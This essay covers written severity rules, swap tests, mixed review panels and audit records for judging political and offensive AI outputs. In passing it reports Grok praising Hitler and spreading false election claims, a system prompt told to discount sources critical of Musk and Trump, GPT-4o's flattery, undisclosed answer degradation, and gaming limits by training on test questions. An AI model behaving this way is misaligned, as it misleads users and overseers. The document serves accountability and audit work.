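| Frequency that triggers action, per million answers on the subject | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Reach that calls for a stronger response, in people per day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | No limit |
| Reversibility | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |
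| Baseline | Ignored | Ignored | Court records and reliable reports | Standard reference works |
| Default response | Suspend the feature | Patch | Patch | Patch, or publish a reason for keeping the answer |
| Time limit | 4 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Condition for return, or for closing the case | No failures in 300,000 test answers | No failures in 30,000 test answers | No failures in 30,000 test answers | Under 5% in a new test |

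The frequency is per million answers on the subject, such as religion. If the company divided by all answers, a model that insulted Hindus every time they came up could still have a tiny failure rate.

Reach is the number of failures per day multiplied by the number of people who see each one. If reach exceeds the limit, or a patch doesn't work in time, the developer goes up one step, from patching to suspending the feature, or from suspending the feature to suspending the whole model. The limit is low for an invented crime because a few readers, such as an employer and some neighbors, can do a lot of damage to the person accused. There is no reach limit for one-sided answers because switching off all political answers would usually do more harm than the slant.

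The role of the baseline also varies. Under the schedule, it doesn't count for violence or insults, for the reason given above, but it does for accusations, because a model that accurately repeats a court's verdict has not failed.

The company can calculate the conditions for return. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. For a rate of 100 per million, or 0.0001, the company therefore needs about 30,000 answers with no failures before it can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. The result holds only if the test questions resemble what users ask. Google promised "extensive testing" before it restored Gemini's images of people. If it had also given a number like this, others could have judged whether the testing was extensive enough.

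Someone still has to grade each incident, and a dramatic complaint can distort the grade. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested language models on written reports of software flaws and found that GPT-4o rated severity correctly just under 50% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly worse, although a frontier model with tools calculated every score correctly in the worked examples. The paper recommends having a model rate only the separate factors and using a formula to calculate the score. Similarly, reviewers using the schedule record the kind of harm, its frequency and its reach, then look up the response in the table, instead of starting by asking whether the output is bad enough to suspend the model.

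The time limits have precedents in data security. An industry alliance called SAFE has proposed that companies warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, report incidents to the alliance within four business days and publish a preliminary report within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A speech failure may need a faster response because the model can repeat it thousands of times while staff discuss it. If staff can't estimate the frequency of violent outputs within four hours, they should assume it is over the limit, but they can wait for better evidence when the problem is a one-sided answer.

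Publishing the limits makes them easier to game. To stop opponents from provoking a suspension, the developer could count failures only when they come from ordinary requests or when the product posts them in public, where bystanders see them. It could also block accounts that provoke failures. The developer might game the limits too, by training the model on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them often makes this harder, even when the limits are public.

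The schedule would have changed at least one real decision. Robby Starbuck and Senator Marsha Blackburn both said Google's models had invented sex-crime allegations against them, but Google removed Gemma from AI Studio only after Blackburn complained. Under the third column, Starbuck's complaint would have triggered the same 24-hour deadline as hers, provided the false claims were frequent enough.

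### Insults to two religious groups

Suppose one chatbot calls Muslims stupid and dishonest in 150 of every million answers about religion, and another says the same about evangelical Christians equally often. In the United States, the first failure would probably anger more people on the left, and the second more people on the right. Each chatbot gives 2 million private answers about religion a day, so about 300 people a day see an insult from each. Both chatbots are over the frequency limit of 100 per million and under the reach limit of 10,000 people, so both companies must patch their models within 24 hours.

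Staff might be tempted to call one of the insults satire. The schedule lets a company exclude satire that users ask for, but only if it does so for both groups.

Even-handed rules can still produce different responses. Suppose the second chatbot instead wrote 100,000 posts about religion a day on a social network, and 1,000 people saw each one. At the same failure rate, it would publish 15 insults a day, reaching 15,000 people. Its owner would have to suspend public replies, while the owner of the private chatbot would only need a patch. The insults to evangelicals would get the stronger response only because more people saw them.

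### When history or law separates the groups

It is harder to compare a chatbot that calls Black Americans naturally criminal with one that says the same about white Americans. The first stereotype helped to justify slavery and segregation. The FBI also records far more hate crimes against Black Americans than against white Americans, who outnumber them by more than four to one. Many people would say that the first insult does more harm and that treating the two identically would be a false equivalence. Others would reply that everyone deserves the same protection from racial insults, whatever happened to their ancestors.

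A developer could take the first view without favoring a group by name. It might lower the frequency limit from 100 to 50 per million when published evidence shows that the insulted group faces a much higher risk of violence or discrimination. If each chatbot produced its insult 60 times per million answers, the company would have to patch the one that insulted Black Americans but would only record the other. At 150 per million, it would have to patch both.

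This adjustment is fair only if any group can qualify on the same evidence. Christians might qualify in a country where mobs attack churches, and Muslims in one where mobs attack mosques. The FDA's attention to children is similar, because it is based on who is more likely to be hurt.

The evidence for the adjustment is incomplete. Hate crime figures show that one group is attacked more often, but not that a chatbot's insult makes an attack more likely. A developer could reasonably decide that this evidence isn't enough and use one limit for everyone. The schedule doesn't resolve that dispute, but under it the company must choose a position before the next incident and give its evidence.

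The law can also treat similar cases differently. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, and the European Court of Human Rights has let convictions for it stand. In 2015 the same court ruled that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for denying that the mass killing of Armenians was genocide. The court gave weight to the history of Holocaust denial in countries that lived through Nazi rule, and to Switzerland's lack of a similar link to the Armenian killings.

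A developer that blocks an answer because of a national law should block it only in that country and record the law as the reason. Otherwise one country's law could affect how severely the answer is rated worldwide. This matters because some laws are partisan. A developer that operates in China may have to remove criticism of the Communist Party, but it shouldn't grade that criticism as harmful anywhere else.

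### The swap test

The swap test checks whether a decision would stand if the political direction were reversed. An employee who isn't making the decision rewrites the incident report, changing the party, politician or group but keeping the severity, frequency and reach the same. A reviewer who hasn't seen the original then decides what to do about the reversed version. If the two decisions differ, the company has to change one or write down why they should differ. For violent outputs, staff would suspend the feature first and run the test afterwards.

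This applies the idea of matched cases from research before a decision is final, when the company can still correct it. It would also have been useful for reviewing instructions. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A reviewer could have asked whether xAI would accept the same instruction about Joe Biden.

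The hard part is finding an equivalent case from the other side of politics. When Grok praised Hitler, it recommended him as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and described putting people in camps. A left-wing equivalent would be a chatbot that recommends Stalin as the person to deal with the rich and describes deporting them to labor camps. Both endorse mass persecution, so praise for an ordinary left-wing politician would be nowhere near equivalent.

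The mirror image must also be as accurate or inaccurate as the original. In 2024 Grok falsely claimed that the Democrats had missed ballot deadlines in nine states. The mirror image is an equally false claim about the Republicans. A true but embarrassing statement about the Republicans would not be comparable, and a company that treated it like the false claim to look balanced would be punishing accuracy. Some outputs have no good mirror image, and reviewers should say so instead of inventing one.

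Passing the test doesn't make a decision right. A company that suspended its model over every rude joke about a politician would pass. A single swap is also weak evidence, since two reviewers may disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. A developer should keep the results of each swap and look for a pattern.

### Commitment in advance

A developer could write its criteria before an incident, because once a scandal has started, everyone knows which side each possible rule would help. Someone who sets a high limit for insults to evangelicals has to accept the same limit for insults to Muslims. Trust and Traction's *Trustworthiness, Viability, and the AI Off Switch*, a short essay on the Fable 5 dispute, argues that trust comes from rules that are "legible in advance, applied consistently, and open to challenge."

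To make the commitment mean something, the company should apply any change only to later incidents. If it discovers during a scandal that a limit is foolish, it can make an exception and explain why, but it shouldn't pretend that the rule was always different.

Fixed rules work badly for failures that nobody expected. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, for example, doesn't fit any column of the schedule, though it was serious enough for OpenAI to roll back the update. The schedule needs a provision for new cases. Staff could use the most similar column, prefer measures that are easy to undo, and have a panel write a new column within 30 days. The new column would apply to the next failure of that kind, whoever it hurt.

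### Mixed panels and written exceptions

A politically mixed panel can catch assumptions that like-minded reviewers share. In one possible design, two members lean left, two lean right and two have no party. Because the panel can't meet at all hours, on-call staff apply the default response within the time limit, and the panel reviews the case within two weeks. The default stands unless a majority of the panel, including at least one member from each side, votes to depart from it.

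This gives the people who write the defaults a lot of power, so the panel should approve the defaults too. Its membership would also have to vary by country. An American panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans may know little about Indian politics and could easily misjudge an answer about Narendra Modi.

Graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had a panel of AI models grade the severity of harmful actions by AI agents. Their grades closely matched those of a fixed rule, but the models shared a blind spot for chains of actions that got worse at each step. A company that used several similar models or people to grade political insults could make the same kind of mistake and be confident in it.

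Exceptions to a speech schedule should be able to raise or lower a score. Anthropic's rule that discretion can only raise a score makes sense for hacking, where the main fear is underrating an attack. Overreacting to political speech also does harm, because it takes lawful opinions and accurate information away from users. The developer should give a written reason for each exception, naming the rule, the fact that makes the case different and the person who approved it. Naming the person matters because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

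The reason should also be general enough to apply to other cases. "This senator is important" would fail, because the company would have to give every senator's complaint the same priority. "The false claim could affect an election tomorrow" would pass, since it applies to any candidate. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's grade, and that company leaders sign off on any decision to overrule the expert. They also want companies to publish the number of these overrides, so that a developer's reputation suffers if it habitually gives low grades.

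Company lawyers may object to this paperwork. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." A memo explaining why the company left a defamatory answer online would be useful evidence for the person defamed. A company that breaks its own published rule could also face a claim that it deceived customers. These legal risks give developers a reason to keep their criteria vague or unwritten.

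The objection is serious, but leaving the reasons unwritten protects the company less than it seems to. People can sue over the output whether or not a memo exists, and without one the company has less evidence that it took reasonable care. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting the use of good-faith incident records in court. Injured people might then lose evidence they need, so the limit would be easier to justify if it covered only the written reasons, and not the outputs or the company's knowledge of earlier complaints.

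### Openly partisan developers

Some people think a private company should not have to treat political cases alike. A conservative magazine doesn't owe liberals equal space, and an AI company could likewise build a model for people who share its values. In the United States, the government might not be able to stop it. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social network's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech, though it hasn't decided how far this applies to a model's answers.

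This is a good argument against forcing every developer to be neutral, but not against written criteria. A partisan developer could publish a schedule with a limit of 100 per million for insults to its own side and 1,000 for insults to the other. Users could then decide whether they wanted that product, and critics could argue about whether the company's bias was acceptable instead of whether it existed. The swap test would still show whether the company was more partisan in practice than it admitted.

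The argument is weaker for a company that advertises its model as balanced or truth-seeking, because its customers have not agreed to a double standard. It is also weaker when people can't easily choose another product, for example because their school or employer has chosen one for them. The argument may let a partisan developer ignore its opponents' complaints about tone, as a magazine can, but the developer would still have little excuse for leaving online a model that was calling for violence against them.

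## How could outsiders check that the criteria are followed?

A developer could publish a severity schedule for political and offensive outputs and then ignore it, and outsiders would probably not notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the commitments in companies' existing safety frameworks are so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. The median framework scored 18%, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use at a rival would reach only 54%. More precise criteria would help, but someone independent would also need to see what the developer did in each case.

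### What the records must contain

An auditor would need seven kinds of record.

| Record | What it contains | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | A label for the exact combination of weights, system prompt, filters and settings | Which version gave a disputed answer |
| Dated change record | Every patch, rollback and suspension, announced or not | How long each fault lasted |
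| Complaints received | The date, the content and the type of complainant, such as a user or an official | Whether powerful people get faster action |
| Severity score | The kind of harm, its frequency and its reach | Whether another person would score it the same way |
| Decision | The response chosen, including none | Whether similar cases got similar responses |
| Reason | The rule applied and any exception to it | Whether the company accepts the same reason in other cases |
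| Condition for return | The test a suspended model had to pass, with the results | Whether the model came back too early |

Records of decisions not to act are the most important of these records, because without them nobody can test whether a company applies its criteria consistently. They are probably also the least likely to exist, since staff seldom write memos about actions they didn't take, and a company's lawyers may prefer not to have such memos written.

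In its voluntary playbook for managing AI risks, the US standards agency NIST suggests that organizations document how they decide which risks to tolerate and list the risks they have accepted or done little about. A log of dismissed complaints would apply the same idea to individual outputs.

The auditor also has to know that the log is complete. The auditor can test this by submitting complaints under ordinary names and seeing whether they appear. If the company leaves out 10% of complaints at random, the chance that 30 test complaints all appear is 0.9^30, or about 4%. To make later edits detectable, the company could publish a daily cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry.

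### Changes that nobody announces

An auditor can't match a complaint to a decision without knowing which version of the model was running, because versions can behave differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models responded to the same questions. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion poll questions, while the June version answered 22.1%. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions.

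GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the poll questions in June, but 27% of its answers had changed. Chance explains only part of this, because running the same version twice changed 3% to 7% of the answers. The share of a set of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly also fell from 21% to 5%, and its refusals shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered through its API. Businesses could tell from the dates which version they were using, but not how or why the behavior had changed. Many people would welcome a chatbot that doesn't give political opinions. But without a change record, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had chosen this behavior or caused it by accident while changing something else.

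Researchers have since built tools to monitor services continuously for such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which shift slightly when anything in the model changes. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details.

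Many providers don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a method that needs only the model's text. It works in three steps:

- **Search:** the tester turns the model's randomness down to the minimum and sends many random inputs, three times each. Most produce the same first word, or piece of a word, every time. The tester keeps the few that don't, because the model's top choices for them are almost exactly tied.
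- **Baseline:** the tester sends these inputs many more times and records how often each answer appears.
- **Monitoring:** the tester repeats the inputs later. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which one answer dominates.

The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, and Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 services.

Such a tool can detect that something has changed, but not what, and new hardware can produce the same signal as new political instructions. It could also miss a filter that acts only on questions about one politician, because random inputs would never trigger the filter. An auditor would therefore also need to repeat a fixed set of political questions, as Chen and colleagues did, and ask the developer to explain any change missing from its log.

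Outsiders also can't rely on a model's name to know whether it has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can change the settings behind a service while keeping the same dated label. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how dishonest providers could recognize test questions and treat them differently, or send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect the cheaper model, even when it handles few requests, by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model.

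Some changes are missing from the records because the developer doesn't know about them. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic found them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model. Outside monitoring could have helped the company as well as its customers.

Some restrictions are deliberate but invisible to the person affected. The system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, describes one that was "not visible to the user" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It weakened answers without notice in an estimated 0.03% of traffic, whereas Fable 5's filters for hacking and biology openly passed requests to an older model. Readers of the system card knew that the restriction existed, but they couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

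Even the open substitutions complicated testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5 handed a task to Claude Opus 4.8, the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators had to separate answers Fable 5 had written alone from those Opus 4.8 had contributed to. An auditor of political answers would have to do the same or risk blaming the wrong model for an insult.

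### How much developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of current disclosure. It scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the questions became stricter and the mix of companies changed. Three groups of questions are relevant to pulling a model.

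| Developer | Monitoring after release | Rules for the model's behavior | Rules for users and their enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 75% | 60% |
| Google | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Meta | 29% | 75% | 40% |
| xAI | 0% | 75% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 43% | 67% | 69% |

Developers are more open about their rules than about what happens after release. The monitoring questions cover topics such as incident reports, user feedback and legal protection for outside researchers. Four companies scored zero on them: xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney.

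Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for its process for reporting security incidents, although the company does not commit to disclosing them. Anthropic got no point for misuse incidents, because it has no stated policy on when it will publish them. It also got no point for feedback, because it told the researchers it could not provide a summary, and a summary of complaints is one of the first things an auditor would request.

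Enforcement figures mostly cover what users do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, for instance, covers the company's detection of illegal content and its action against accounts. Such reports can show how many people a company banned for misusing a model, but not how often the model insulted someone and the company took no action.

All 13 companies publish a change log, but six, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, publish no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompts, and xAI has published Grok's since 2025, but a published prompt doesn't prove that the same text is running. Companies can also become less open over time. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI described in some detail how it enforced its usage rules for GPT-4, but disclosed much less for its later model o3.

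Reports to authorities don't supply the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, and the legal duties that have since taken effect in California and the EU mainly cover grave harm. None of the index's 100 questions asks for a record of decisions to pull a model or keep it running, so a company could score 100 and outsiders still couldn't audit those decisions for political consistency.

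### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Social media companies already submit records of this kind in huge numbers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, limits its visibility or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each statement includes the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the date, and whether software made the decision.

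The database holds billions of statements in a common format, so researchers can compare companies that used to choose which figures to publish. But Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analyzed 353 million entries from its first 100 days, checked them against the platforms' own transparency reports, and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. The entries also leave out the posts themselves, so nobody can judge from the database alone whether a removal was right.

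The database's most serious gap, for testing consistency, is that it includes only restrictions. If a platform removes an insult to one party and keeps an equally bad insult to the other, only the removal is recorded. The law requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided, but those replies don't go into the database. An equivalent database for AI models would have to include such replies.

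### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds through a trust, can review Meta's decisions not to act. It began taking cases in 2020, and since 2021 people have been able to appeal Meta's decisions to leave posts up as well as its decisions to take them down. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, and it publishes its reasons.

The best-known case before Facebook's Oversight Board concerned the conditions for ending a suspension. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite penalties, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty that could also apply to other users. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest. An outside body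 had made a company replace an improvised decision with a written rule, although the rule came after the suspension it covered.

Meta's Oversight Board can examine very few cases. In 2021 it received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, overturning Meta's original decision in 14 of them. It also relies on Meta for information, and that year it concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a program that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Meta can also change the rules. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its policy on hateful speech, and the board later criticized it for making these changes hastily.

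A similar board for AI would need the power to review whether the developer should have patched or suspended the model, as well as to rule on single answers. Removing a post ends the matter, but a model can produce the same insult in different words a minute later.

### METR and the redacted evidence

METR reviews AI developers in more depth because its staff can see internal data. When it investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, it reconstructed what hundreds of agents had done and why, which outsiders could not have learned by questioning a chatbot. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

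METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based that judgment on what it expected from future models, so METR's work may not have been the cause. Still, METR had contradicted Anthropic's published account within about three months, on a matter covered by one of Anthropic's thresholds.

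Readers can't check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is plausible for research methods, and METR at least told readers how important the missing evidence was. A log of political complaints would contain few such secrets, so similar redactions would be harder to justify.

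METR has no legal right to enter a company, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions can decline the next review. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained more generally that developers' external evaluators were not truly independent. In the index's July 2026 edition, the institute was still urging Meta to set up an auditing mechanism for its safety framework.

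### A worked audit

With a complete log, an auditor could test a developer's political consistency directly. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor draws 120 pairs of complaints from a year's log. Each pair has one complaint about an output that offended the left and one about an output that offended the right, with the two outputs matched in kind, frequency and reach. Some of the complaints led to action and many did not. The auditor matches on the recorded facts and ignores the developer's severity scores, because if staff had habitually underrated insults to one side, matching on their scores would hide the bias.

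An assistant then replaces names and parties with neutral labels, such as "a senator" or "a religious group". If the developer's schedule gives extra protection to groups at higher risk of violence, the assistant notes in the file whether the group qualifies, without naming it. Six panelists, chosen for political balance, apply the schedule to each case and vote on whether the schedule called for action. A tie counts as no action. They also guess the political direction of each case. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the labels have failed to hide it.

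| | Outputs that offended the left | Outputs that offended the right |
|---|---|---|
| Panel favored action, developer acted | 36 | 24 |
| Panel favored action, developer did not act | 9 | 21 |
| Panel opposed action, developer acted | 6 | 3 |
| Panel opposed action, developer did not act | 69 | 72 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |
| Agreement | 87.5% | 80% |

The panel and the developer agreed in 201 of 240 cases (84%), but they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance because both declined to act in most cases. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, since the two people who scored each answer for the transparency index agreed only 89.4% of the time on the much simpler question of whether a company had disclosed something.

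The pattern of disagreement between the panel and the developer matters more than the total. The panel thought action was needed in 45 cases that offended the left and 45 that offended the right. The developer did not act in 9 of the cases that offended the left (20%) and 21 of those that offended the right (47%). By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

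If the log had contained only the cases where the developer acted, the panel would have approved 36 of the 42 actions over outputs that offended the left (86%) and 24 of the 27 over outputs that offended the right (89%). The developer would have looked even-handed, because none of its 30 omissions would have been in the log.

The result would be strong evidence of unequal treatment but not proof of a political motive. The disguise may have removed details that made some insults worse, or staff may have known facts that weren't in the file. Before publishing, the auditor should let the developer explain each of the 30 omissions and check whether the developer accepted the same explanations in cases from the other side. Some outputs, such as a claim about a stolen election, can't be disguised, so the auditor should report them separately.

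### Cost, privacy and access

A large developer can afford an audit of this size. If six panelists each spend ten minutes on each of 240 cases, the audit takes 240 hours. Keeping the log takes more staff time, because staff must score every complaint, including the frivolous ones. A small company could score every serious complaint and a random sample of minor ones.

Privacy is a harder problem because complaints may include private conversations, and a person whom a model has falsely accused of a crime won't want the accusation to circulate again. The auditor could read the originals on the developer's premises, give the panel only the disguised versions, and publish totals. The public would then have to trust the auditor, as it trusts the accountants who check a company's books.

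Developers also have security reasons for limiting disclosure. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers that publicizing security incidents would show attackers its weak points and make its security leaders spend time on worried customers. That is a good reason to delay publishing a working jailbreak, but it hardly applies when an ordinary question produced an insult, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing about it.

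Outside testers may also need to keep their questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions. A political auditor who reuses secret questions would face the same problem, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to pass.

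Selective access may be the most damaging of these problems. A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a friendly one and discourage others. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who report security flaws in good faith, but Stanford CRFM notes that this promise excludes model testing and problems with content. The promise would therefore not protect a researcher looking for political double standards.

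A regulator or an industry body could reduce the developer's influence over auditors by drawing them at random from an approved list and paying them from a common fund. Auditors could have the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's consent, along with the number of redactions and the reason for each. If government officials approve the auditors, they might favor those who share their politics. Requiring approval from both major parties would help in the United States, though not in a country where one party controls the regulator.
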